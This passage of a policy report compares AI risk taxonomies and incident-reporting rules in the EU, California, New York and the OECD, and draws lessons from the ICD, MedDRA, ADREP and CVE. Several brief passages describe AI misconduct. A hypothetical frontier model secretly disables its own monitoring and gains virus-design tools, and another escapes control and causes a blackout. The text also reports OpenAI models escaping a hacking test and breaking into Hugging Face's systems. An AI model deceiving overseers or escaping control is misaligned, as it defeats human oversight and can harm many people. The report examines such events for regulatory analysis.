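- NIST's depends on measuring the risk in the setting where people use the system.
- ISO's depends on the organisation's own assessment, which it repeats and improves over time.

The hospital's system could be high-risk in law and low-risk by measurement, for instance if radiologists examine every scan within the hour anyway. Averaging these into "medium" would be useless, since the legal duties for a high-risk system apply in full however well it performs. A hospital that recorded only the measurement might overlook those duties, while one that recorded only the legal class would not know which of its high-risk systems most needed attention. Keeping all three seems right and takes little more than two extra columns.

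The eight domains are less certain. The paper applies them to two hypothetical systems, one for medical scans and one for credit scoring, but not to a real company. It proposes measuring how much duplicated work the domains save and how many gaps they reveal. The gap measure matters more, because a crosswalk that saved a lot of work by hiding gaps would be worse than having no crosswalk.

### Letting language models do the matching

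Reading hundreds of policies by hand is slow, and language models could do much of the work. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of Japan's AI Safety Institute had five models compare a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute with nine other documents. For each of 15 activities, such as sharing information about incidents, the models scored how similar the agenda was to each document, from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical).

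Three researchers also scored two of the nine pairs. The models' scores differed from the researchers' by between 1 and 2 points on average. The published scores imply that the researchers' scores differed from each other by only about 0.8 points on average.

The researchers did not always agree either. They gave scores of 4, 5 and 2 when comparing how the British agenda and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan treat international cooperation. They worked from model-written summaries, so they might have disagreed more if each had read the original documents. Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models and having people review the results. All five models were open-weight, and today's best models would probably do better.

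The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* tries automatic classification on a much larger scale. It uses a language model to classify about 1,000 laws, standards and other documents by criteria that include the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) introduced a pilot version with over 950 documents from an archive kept by Georgetown's CSET.

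According to CSET, the team first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six documents is a small sample, and CSET's summary does not give the model's rate of agreement with the reviewers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative spot-checks for mistakes and says systematic validation is still under way.

The pilot used a five-point scale for how well a document covered each risk. The newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, reports that the April 2026 update replaced this with a more reliable three-point scale and changed the model's instructions to make it less overconfident. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, give the new definitions:

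- none: the document does not mention the risk
- minimal: it mentions the risk in at most a few sentences, without specific measures
- good: it sets out clear measures against the risk, typically in at least a paragraph

A coarser scale makes agreement between a model and a person easier, because scores that would have been adjacent on a finer scale may now be the same. It also loses detail, since a single paragraph about fraud and a 50-page law on the subject can both count as "good".

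The model also tends to overstate which risks documents cover. The MIT team reports that it marks documents as covering risks when they only contain the language of governance. The problem was worst for "governance failure", the risk that rules and oversight do not keep up with AI, because almost any law describes some form of oversight but few discuss how it might fail. The pilot ranked this among the most covered risks, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative later warned on one of its dashboards that the model did not interpret the category well enough to support that finding.

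Hung and colleagues describe rules that address this directly by counting a document only if it explains how governance might fail or become ineffective. Even so, "governance failure" appears in 267 of the 684 US federal documents they analysed (39%), second only to security vulnerabilities. American legislators may worry about it that much, or the model may still be counting too many documents. Checking a random sample of the 267 by hand would help show which.

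A more basic error could affect another result. In an appendix, Hung and colleagues swap the description of fraud with that of cyberattacks and weapons. This may be only a mistake in the table, but if the model used the swapped descriptions, the 160 documents counted under fraud are really about weapons and cyberattacks. The paper finds that only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, although experts consider that sector extremely vulnerable to fraud. So low a share would be unsurprising if the documents were about weapons.

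The sample also limits what the map can show. Most of the documents are American, and most of those are federal. The archive usually leaves out general laws that do not mention AI, so a bank's duty to prevent fraud would not count even if it applied fully to AI scams. Hung and colleagues therefore present low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof that a risk is unregulated.

### Which disagreements a crosswalk can handle

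Crosswalks handle differences in terminology well if their makers compare definitions. One group can keep using "hallucination" and another "confabulation", and each can still find the other's records. Comparing definitions also prevents false matches when taxonomies use the same term, such as "systemic risk", to mean different things.

When two taxonomies are structured differently, a crosswalk is enough to translate between them if they differ only in granularity and the question is about the broader categories. If they use different facets, such as cause and harm, people also need labels for individual incidents or a count for each combination of categories.

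A crosswalk cannot resolve substantive disagreement, and may not reveal it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found that their taxonomy directly covers seven of NIST's 12 risks of generative AI, partly covers four, and has no match for intellectual property. They left that gap because an audit of an AI system cannot settle questions of copyright or patents. A company that rejected "AI welfare and rights" as meaningless would also show no match for it in its own crosswalk. Readers could distinguish a limit of scope from a disagreement only if the crosswalk gave a reason for each missing match.

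## Official attempts at common terms and a common incident report

A crosswalk connects existing taxonomies. Governments have also tried to agree on definitions and a standard incident report before each country builds its own system, which would then be expensive to change.

### The EU-US list of terms

An early attempt was the 2023 *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council, a forum for European and American officials. The council's experts agreed on definitions of 65 terms. For many terms, they compared a European definition with an American one, then chose one, merged the two or wrote their own.

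The European definition of "safety" was about reducing the risk of accidents, such as harmful behaviour by a system whose designers gave it the wrong objective. The American definition came from ISO and required that AI systems not endanger life, health, property or the environment. The experts chose the ISO definition, which covers harm from any cause. If hackers made a household robot attack its owner, the robot would be unsafe under the agreed definition, but the attack might not count as an accident under the European one. The experts preferred the European definition of "reliability", which requires a system to behave as expected even with unfamiliar inputs.

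The experts were not aiming for complete harmonisation, because the two legal systems may sometimes need different definitions. They also set aside 41 terms as "pending", since lawmakers or other institutions were still defining them and the experts did not want to interfere. The EU was negotiating its AI Act at the time. The pending terms included:

- harm, risk, incident and misuse
- artificial intelligence, generative AI and foundation models
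- developer, provider, operator and user
- deepfake, biometric data and emotion recognition system
- training data, testing data and data quality

The list therefore defined "big data" but none of the words that a shared incident report would need most. Leaving them out was understandable, because a definition of "incident" agreed in 2023 could have contradicted the AI Act a year later. But it also made agreement easier, since the experts skipped many of the terms that would decide who has to do what.

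### Silence as consensus

The second edition followed in April 2024. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council had asked outside experts for comments over four weeks in late 2023 and received 34 contributions. Its own experts then amended 24 terms and added 13. Four of the additions seem to come from the pending list: AI system, deepfake, training data and the life cycle of an AI system. The definition of a deepfake came from the AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved by then. Harm, risk, incident and misuse still had no definitions, and the Council's experts had discarded any comments on pending terms.

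Another 24 of the original 65 terms had drawn no comments. The council's experts took this as evidence of an "emerging consensus", presumably because people had a chance to object and did not.

This is weak evidence. Suppose one expert in ten disliked a definition. If all of them complained, the chance of hearing no complaint from 34 contributors would be 0.9³⁴, or about 3%. But if only one in five of them complained, it would be 0.98³⁴, or about 50%. Contributors may also say nothing because a term doesn't interest them. Asking them to mark each definition as acceptable or not would have given much better evidence.

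No third edition seems to have followed. The council's April 2024 meeting was its last at ministerial level under President Biden, and the Trump administration has since moved away from some of the assumptions behind the list. The second edition describes trustworthy AI as fair, "with harmful bias managed", but the new administration has treated some attempts to manage bias as a source of bias.

### The OECD's common report

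*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a set of questions that any country could use. It argues that countries should align their reports now because doing so later would be costly. Two members of the EU-US group, Irina Orssich of the European Commission and Elham Tabassi of NIST, also helped lead the OECD's expert group on incidents.

The OECD team collected 88 criteria (pieces of information that a report could include) from four sources: its framework for classifying AI systems, its portal of product recalls, its incident monitor, and the AI Incident Database. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 that they considered essential, for a total of 29.

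Three of the four sources belong to the OECD, so a criterion could count as common even if it appeared only in OECD sources. The team also chose almost two thirds of the final criteria by judgement rather than by whether they were common.

Only seven of the 29 are mandatory. The OECD article *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a case that shows how they work. Scammers used deepfakes to convince a woman that she was in contact with Brad Pitt, and she gave them €830,000. If she reported it, her answers might be:

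| Mandatory criterion | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Title | Deepfake celebrity scam |
| Description | Scammers posed as an actor with AI-generated images and videos, then asked for money |
| How the AI system is related to the incident | Overreliance and intentional misuse |
| Information about the submitter | Email address; "I am an affected stakeholder" |
| Supporting material | The fake images and her bank records |
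| Severity | Incident |
| Type of harm | Economic; psychological |

The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisations behind it are all optional. The woman's report could therefore be complete without identifying when or where the scam happened. If her bank also reported it, a database could easily count one scam as two, much as the OECD's monitor created several records of the New Hampshire calls. Optional fields allow reports from witnesses, who often don't know such details, but a mandatory field with an "unknown" option would do the same and also remind people to enter the date if they know it. Sidhu and colleagues mention a similar approach, in which reporters mark dates as known, estimated or unknown.

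Some of the answer options also combine different problems. "Overreliance and intentional misuse" is a single option, so it would cover both a lawyer who trusts an invented court case and a scammer who clones a voice. An optional question about wrongful use can separate the two, but only if someone answers it.

Requiring information about the submitter could also deter employees who want to report their own company anonymously. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes anonymity among seven ways in which reporting systems differ:

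1. the policy goal
2. who submits and receives reports
3. which types of incident they cover
4. whether harm must already have happened
5. whether reporting is compulsory
6. whether reporters can stay anonymous
7. what happens after a report

The OECD's framework leaves most of these choices to governments. One country could use it to make companies report deaths, and another to let anyone report anything. Their reports would have the same fields, but comparing the totals would be meaningless.

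### Who uses the OECD's framework

The OECD's policy database lists the *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* as active and non-binding. No government seems to have adopted it as its official report. The OECD planned to test it by letting the public submit incidents to its own monitor.

The EU has come closest. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice that accompanied a draft report template, presents the EU's approach as seeking alignment with the OECD's. But according to Sidhu and colleagues, the two ask for different information:

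| Subject | European Commission | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Database ID, serial number and software version | Context of use, degree of autonomy and any interaction with other systems |
| Cause | Open questions at first; definitive causes in a later report | A choice of categories from the start |
| People affected | Mainly users | Groups such as children, businesses and trade unions |

These differences suit different purposes. A regulator needs to know which product to inspect, while the OECD wants to compare incidents across countries. But the focus on users could leave out victims such as the woman in the Brad Pitt scam, who lost her money without using the AI system herself.

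In a third set of questions, CSET proposes asking for technical documents, such as the developer's description of the model, and asking how far the harm can be put right. Sidhu and colleagues point out that some of this information may be impossible to know soon after an incident, so it might be better to ask for it later.

### Three laws and two definitions

The laws on reporting differ more than the forms do. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* applies to companies that provide high-risk AI systems. They must report a "serious incident", which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

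- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, a "critical safety incident" is any of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
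- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. None of the three laws defines "incident" on its own, and neither does the EU-US list.

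| | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Must harm have happened? | Yes | Not if the model deceives its developer | Same as California |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | |

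Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced the New York deadline when she signed the Act in December 2025. The Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A company operating in both states could use one definition to recognise an incident but would still have to meet two deadlines.

The European deadlines are outer limits. A company must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and it can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could hide the cause.

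### Three invented events

Suppose the following events happen in 2028, when all three laws should apply:

- A housing agency's new AI system wrongly stops benefits for 300 people, nearly all from one ethnic minority.
- A thief copies the weights of a frontier model, and the police recover them before anyone uses them.
- A frontier model doing routine work for its developer secretly disables the monitoring of its own actions and gains access to tools for designing viruses.

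| Event | EU, Article 73 | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly stopped benefits | Yes, if this breaches EU law on discrimination | No | No |
| Stolen model, nobody hurt | No | No | No |
| Model deceives its developer | No | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Same as California |

Article 73 and SB 53 would each produce one report, so the annual totals for Europe and California would match even though the reports covered different events.

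Whether the wrongly stopped benefit payments must be reported depends on who lost them. If the errors had affected 300 people at random, the losses would be just as large, but there might be no breach of fundamental rights and so no duty to report. In California and New York, even 300,000 wrongly stopped payments would not have to be reported, because they would not involve theft of a model, loss of control or a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

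The stolen model is the most surprising case, because SB 53 exists largely to prevent catastrophes and theft of a powerful model could lead to one, yet the law requires a report only once someone has died or been injured. The EU has a separate reporting duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The code of practice for these models treats theft of the weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories should report within five days. The EU would therefore probably learn about the theft, but under a different part of the AI Act from the one that covers the benefits case. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* describes the separate form for such reports.

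If the deceptive model had hidden a bug in a spreadsheet, it would be hard to argue that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, so California and New York would probably not require a report. If the developer had set up the situation to test whether the model would deceive it, neither state's definition would apply.

Some events would have to be reported in the EU, New York and California, but by different deadlines. Suppose a frontier model that helps to run a power grid escapes its developer's control and causes a long blackout in which hospital patients die. The developer would have two days to report the disruption in the EU, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, shortened to 24 hours if more lives were in imminent danger.

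### Whether the European duty has started

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* (2026) lists incident reporting as in force since that date. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days before that date. Its text, on EUR-Lex, postpones the first three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 73 is in a different chapter. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, obligations that the Omnibus does not specifically address keep their original dates.

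But the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as deciding who gets benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products. Until the first of those dates, Article 73 may be in force without applying to anyone. A court could disagree with this reading, but a company that failed to report an incident today would have a good defence.

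The Omnibus exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. Even unchanged systems must comply by August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities. If the housing agency had bought its system in 2026 and left it unchanged, its supplier might not have had to report the wrongly stopped benefits in 2028.

The Commission is also late with its guidance, which Article 73 required by August 2025. It published only a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The delay matters because the hardest cases, such as the benefits case, depend on how companies should interpret "serious" and "indirectly".

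### One duty, several recipients

Even within the EU, serious incidents will be reported to different authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office will receive the incident reports about these systems. A company will therefore report incidents with a hiring tool to the AI Office if it built the tool on its own model, but to a national authority if it used another company's.

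Product-specific rules divide the reports further. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. If a diagnostic system missed a tumour and the patient died, the manufacturer would report the death under medical device law. If the system missed tumours more often in one ethnic group, the manufacturer might have to report that under the AI Act. For machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to write the AI Act's reporting duty into the machinery rules instead.

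These arrangements spare companies from reporting the same event twice, but counting the deaths that AI caused in Europe would require combining several sets of reports. National authorities must pass reports of serious incidents under Article 73 to the Commission, but these will not cover deaths reported only under other laws.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report this event but might not require reports of similar ones in future.

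California's definition is harder to apply. No deaths or injuries are known, so the break-in would qualify only if the models had deceived OpenAI to evade its controls and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definition exempts deception during tests designed to elicit it, but a test designed to elicit hacking might not count.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent incidents, including how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. Existing reports had probably not given the Commission a full count, since it still had to ask for one.

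### Global standards and the Manchester Compact

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, expects more incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, often crossing borders. Uuk reports that the EU is seeking global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

International standards provide only part of what such rules would need. ISO/IEC 27035-1, a standard for managing information security incidents, would suit the theft of a model but not the wrongly stopped benefits. ISO and IEC do not seem to have published an equivalent for AI incidents in general. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request European standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws. These standards should reduce duplicate work for companies, but they concern how to build compliant systems more than how to report failures.

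The newest proposal came on 30 November 2026, when the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes China and India, which are not OECD members, so an agreement there could reach further than the OECD's framework.

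Countries could agree to disclose incidents without agreeing on what an incident is. If their agreement left the definition to each government, the United States might disclose escaped models, the EU might disclose cases of discrimination, and China might disclose politically forbidden content, and all three would be complying. Adopting the OECD's definition would avoid this, but it would exclude cases where a model deceived its developer without causing harm, unless governments agreed to disclose hazards too.

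### The International AI Safety Report's categories

The nearest thing to an internationally written classification of AI risks is probably the *International AI Safety Report*. Independent experts write it under Yoshua Bengio, with advice from a panel that governments and international organisations nominate. It divides risks from general-purpose AI into three classes, which stayed the same in the February 2026 edition while the risks within them changed:

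| Class | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability; bias; loss of control | Unreliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

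The report no longer has separate headings for bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, because the experts narrowed it to emerging risks from the most capable systems. This does not mean they stopped regarding the other risks as harmful, but a government that used the headings as a checklist would have dropped several risks from its list in a year.

Like the DeepMind taxonomy, the three classes mix facets. Malicious use and malfunctions are causes, while systemic risks are defined by their breadth. If a company deliberately used AI to manipulate millions of people into depending on its chatbot, the case could fit both malicious use and the systemic risk to human autonomy. This overlap matters little in a review of evidence, which can discuss the case twice, but it would be a problem in official counts.

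More than 30 countries and international organisations backed the 2026 edition, including the UK, China, India and the EU. *Time* reported that the United States, which had backed the previous edition, declined to back this one. The lack of US support makes it weaker as a common classification, because many of the leading AI developers are American. The countries that did back it contributed to a review of the science, but they are not obliged to use its categories in their laws or incident reports.

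## How medicine, aviation and cybersecurity built shared classifications

Doctors, drug regulators, accident investigators and computer security teams all kept incompatible records before they agreed on shared classifications. Their four best-known systems show what harmonisation takes, but all four succeeded, so a feature they share may also have been present in attempts that failed.

### The International Classification of Diseases

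The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) assigns codes to diseases, injuries and causes of death, so that countries can compare, for example, how many people die of measles. It began in 1893, when the French statistician Jacques Bertillon drew up a list of causes of death. The World Health Organization (WHO) took it over in 1948 and extended it to illnesses that do not kill.

The current version, ICD-11, has more than 17,000 diagnostic categories, according to WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026). Work on it began in 2007 and involved over 300 specialists from 55 countries, according to Wikipedia's article *ICD-11*. WHO's members endorsed ICD-11 in 2019, and it took effect in 2022. Anyone can propose changes on a public platform, and WHO has processed more than 18,000 proposals from 99 countries.

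WHO's constitution allows its assembly to adopt binding rules on naming diseases, so member states have a legal duty to use the ICD for their statistics. Money is probably a stronger incentive, because many health systems pay hospitals or insurers partly by diagnosis code. ICD10monitor's *Where in the World is ICD-11?* gives the example of Medicare, the US health programme for older people, which uses the American version, ICD-10-CM, to adjust its payments to private insurers.

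The same payments make national versions hard to abandon. ICD-10-CM has more than 70,000 codes, about five times as many as WHO's ICD-10, because American insurers want details that global statistics don't need. American hospitals started using it only in 2015, 25 years after WHO's members endorsed ICD-10. Australia also has its own version, ICD-10-AM. *Health Classifications Update Number 8* (2025), from Australia's health statistics agency, AIHW, reports that officials were just starting on a business case for replacing it with ICD-11. WHO had stopped maintaining ICD-10 in 2018, according to its *ICD-11 Implementation*. By May 2026, 132 countries were at some stage of adopting ICD-11, from planning to daily use.

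A new revision can change the statistics even if nobody's health changes. To measure this, statisticians code the same deaths under both revisions and calculate a comparability ratio for each cause:

Comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under the new revision ÷ deaths assigned to it under the old one

Before switching from ICD-9 to ICD-10, the US National Center for Health Statistics classified most American deaths from 1996 under both versions and calculated the ratio of the new count to the old for each cause. The ratio was about 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia, mainly because the new rules more often treated pneumonia as a result of another illness. For Alzheimer's disease, it was about 1.55. Without these ratios, the switch would have looked like a sharp fall in deaths from influenza and pneumonia and a sharp rise in deaths from Alzheimer's.

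### MedDRA and adverse drug reactions

The ICD was not detailed enough for drug regulators, who also need to record symptoms, test results and faulty products. In the 1990s they used several other terminologies, including COSTART in the United States and J-ART in Japan, so a company might have to code the same rash differently for each market. Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States therefore developed the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). The new terminology incorporated terms from the older systems and came into use in 1999, according to Enzyklopädie Dermatologie's *MedDRA*.

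MedDRA has five levels. The lowest contains more than 81,000 terms (Sharma, 2021, *Introduction to MedDRA*), including "heart attack", which a doctor might report. "Heart attack" belongs to the preferred term "myocardial infarction", one level up, and three levels above that is "cardiac disorders", one of the broadest classes. Companies can therefore keep a reporter's wording while regulators count cases under the preferred term.

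A preferred term in MedDRA can belong to several broad classes. Influenza, for example, is both an infection and a respiratory disorder. MedDRA lists it under both but makes infection its primary class, and totals use only the primary class, so people can find a case under either heading without counting it twice. Taxonomies of AI harm could adopt the same rule for cases such as the bank chatbot that exposed private data and caused a theft.

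Drug companies use MedDRA because the EU and Japan require it in safety reports, and a company that breaks the reporting rules can lose permission to sell its drugs. Under the international guidelines, a report counts only if it has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction, but it does not need proof that the drug caused the reaction.

Australia's drug regulator, the TGA, explains that a dedicated organisation maintains the MedDRA dictionary and issues two versions a year. MedDRA MSSO's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022) reports that the organisation accepted 871 of the 1,083 change requests it considered for that version (80%). The version changed only the two lowest levels, so the broader categories stayed the same. When a lowest-level term becomes obsolete, the maintainers mark it as no longer current instead of deleting it, which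 keeps old reports readable.

### ADREP and aviation accidents

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, collects accident reports using a taxonomy called ADREP. ICAO describes it as a set of attributes, such as injury level, damage and phase of flight, each with its own list of values. Classification theory calls this structure faceted. ICAO's *ADREP 2000 taxonomy* (2010) was 235 pages long.

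The most important attribute is the class of occurrence. *Occurrence Class Taxonomy*, from the aviation safety site SKYbrary, quotes the definitions. An accident must happen after someone boards an aircraft intending to fly and before everyone has left it. It must also involve a death or serious injury, significant damage to the aircraft, or an aircraft that is missing or completely inaccessible. Most of this is easy to check, and the definition specifies that small dents in the aircraft's skin don't count.

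ICAO defines a serious incident as one whose circumstances indicate "that an accident nearly occurred". This is no more precise than the near-miss category that the OECD's experts dropped from their AI definitions for lack of an objective test. ICAO kept its category and published examples, such as a near collision that forces a pilot to swerve. Investigators in different countries can compare new cases with these examples, although the examples don't settle every case.

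Aviation authorities also allow some categories to overlap. Canada assigns each report one or more of 27 occurrence categories, according to *Natural Language Processing of Aviation Occurrence Reports for Safety Management* (2023). If a plane hits birds and then runs off the runway, the report can go under both bird strikes and runway excursions.

ICAO's member states have a treaty obligation to investigate and report accidents. ICAO rejects notifications that omit mandatory fields, according to SKYbrary's *Reporting metadata specification* (2025). Under EU law, reports from 65 authorities also go to a central database, which uses ICAO's ADREP taxonomy and holds records of about 2.3 million occurrences (Kolomiiets, 2026, *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*).

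Even so, aviation records are far from uniform. Kolomiiets notes that one crash can appear in three countries' files with a different identifier, class and death count in each. Of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023, only 57% had a published final report. The unit of record also varies. Kolomiiets's dataset, compiled from 128 sources, records each aircraft involved as a separate occurrence, so a collision between two planes counts twice.

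Detailed categories work less well than broad ones. Hieminga and Turkoglu, in *Risks Associated with Aircraft Maintenance in European Commercial Air Transport*, examined 7,158 maintenance incidents from the EU database. Only 36% of the labels for contributing events came from the maintenance branch of the taxonomy, and barely half of those reached its most detailed level. In 22% of the reports, the description of what happened was blank, even though the law requires reports to be filed.

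ICAO is currently updating ADREP, which can disrupt long-term comparisons. Comparisons can avoid much of this disruption by using facts that hardly depend on the taxonomy. For example, Kolomiiets cites a study that compared the risk of death per passenger boarding across several decades. Calculating that risk also requires data on how many people flew, and equivalent data isn't public for most AI systems.

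Investigators often use a separate taxonomy for human error, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which the US Navy first used for military accidents. Tests of whether people apply it consistently have produced different results. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* had 125 safety professionals classify 95 causes of accidents immediately after a training course, and found the system reliable. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011) found low agreement among air traffic controllers and human factors specialists in a small military organisation. The second test is probably closer to everyday use, because the first gave participants causes that someone had already extracted from the accident reports, which is one of the hardest parts of the job.

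### CVE and CWE in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has one list for individual flaws and another for types of flaw. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly known flaw in a product its own number. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues more than 900 types of weakness, according to *Reading Between the Code Lines* (2026). MITRE, an American non-profit, runs both with US government funding.

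CVE has a fairly clear unit of record, because two flaws normally get separate numbers if a developer could fix them separately. The programme has grown by letting other organisations assign numbers. By mid-2025, 458 organisations in 40 countries could do so, according to *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026).

Software companies take part largely because their customers' security tools look up flaws by CVE number, so a flaw without a number is easy to overlook. No treaty requires them to take part. Zhang and colleagues add that US government mandates and the payment card industry's rules rely on the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds types and severity scores to CVE records.

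The CVE system is now under strain because AI has made flaws much easier to find. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), one tracker counted 97,664 new CVEs in 2026 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Another tracker had counted 100,222 by the day before, about 3% more, even though both use the same numbering system.

People agree less on the type of flaw. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) used an AI tool to check the CWE labels of 15,556 flaws against the code and other evidence. The NVD's label exactly matched the tool's for 49.7% of the flaws. Another 31.4% of the labels were defensible alternatives, and 3.6% contradicted the evidence. The tool chose the right label only 85% of the time in a test on 100 flaws, so some of the mismatches are probably errors by the tool. But the researchers reviewed the 564 labels that seemed to contradict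 the evidence and confirmed that 434 were wrong.

Many of the errors came from confusing causes with consequences, which is also common in AI taxonomies. One program could reuse a number that should be used only once in encryption, which let attackers recover a secret key. The NVD filed this flaw under exposure of sensitive information, which was the result, although CWE is supposed to identify the underlying mistake.

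Agreement can be much higher in a narrow field. *An Empirical Study on Virtual Reality Software Security Weaknesses* (2025) reports that two researchers checked 318 labelled weaknesses and reached a kappa of 0.88, which is on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

Organisations also disagree about how severe flaws are. Zhang and colleagues compared the NVD's severity scores with those from 266 of the organisations that assign CVE numbers. For 73% of these organisations, at least half of the flaws that both they and the NVD had scored differed in one or more of the eight components. Counting flaws that only the organisation scored as agreements lowers the figure to 48%.

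People can exchange records despite these disagreements because a CVE number does not depend on the flaw's type or severity. If an analyst corrects a label or replaces the whole scoring system, the number still refers to the same flaw.

The programme's main weakness is its reliance on one government. CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* reports that in April 2025 the programme's contract came within a day of expiring before the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended it. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that a new contract has removed the immediate danger, but the EU's cybersecurity agency has launched its own system of identifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* calls for other countries to share the funding and for more inclusive governance. CISA says it should lead the programme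 and warns that private owners would have conflicts of interest.

### Several classifications in each field

None of these fields has a single classification for everything. Besides the ICD, WHO has one classification for how well people function and is developing another for treatments. A patient with a broken hip could have one code for the fracture, another for difficulty walking and a third for the operation. If a painkiller then caused a rash, a regulator would record the rash in MedDRA.

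WHO provides mappings between the ICD and other terminologies, including MedDRA. According to WHO's *ICD-11 2026 Release* (2026), these mappings support exchange but do not redefine meaning. Medicine's experience therefore supports having a few official classifications with separate purposes rather than one that replaces all the others.

### Disputes that a classification hides

A classification can become standard without anyone settling the disputes behind it. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that successful classifications hide these disputes. People who fill in a form don't see the arguments over which boxes to include or the views of those who lost. Bowker and Star discuss the ICD at length, and they also examine racial classification in South Africa under apartheid.

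A 1950 law required the government to assign every resident to a race, which determined where they could live, which schools they could attend and whom they could marry. The law defined white people by their appearance and by whether others generally accepted them as white, but many people thought of race as a matter of descent. The legal definition and descent gave the same answer for most families, so officials could ignore the contradiction.

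Sandra Laing and her parents were officially white, but she had darker skin and curlier hair than they did. In 1966, when she was ten, her school expelled her and officials reclassified her as "Coloured", the term for people of mixed descent. Her father fought the decision. The next year parliament gave more weight to descent, and she became officially white again, though nothing about her had changed. As an adult she had children with a black man, and she had to ask to become "Coloured" again so that she could legally live with her family.

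At each stage her official record listed one race, with no sign that the government had used two incompatible definitions. AI taxonomies have far less power over people's lives, but they can hide disputes in a similar way. A reader who sees that a model scored well on "bias" can't tell whether its developers tried to equalise error rates between groups or to remove political opinions from its answers.

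Bowker and Star's argument is better read as a reason to record who made each classification decision and which alternatives they rejected. They do not conclude that people should stop classifying, which would be impossible. The comparability ratios for causes of death provide part of this record by showing how much a change in the rules affected the numbers.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

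| System | Unit of record | What qualifies | Who can insist |
|---|---|---|---|
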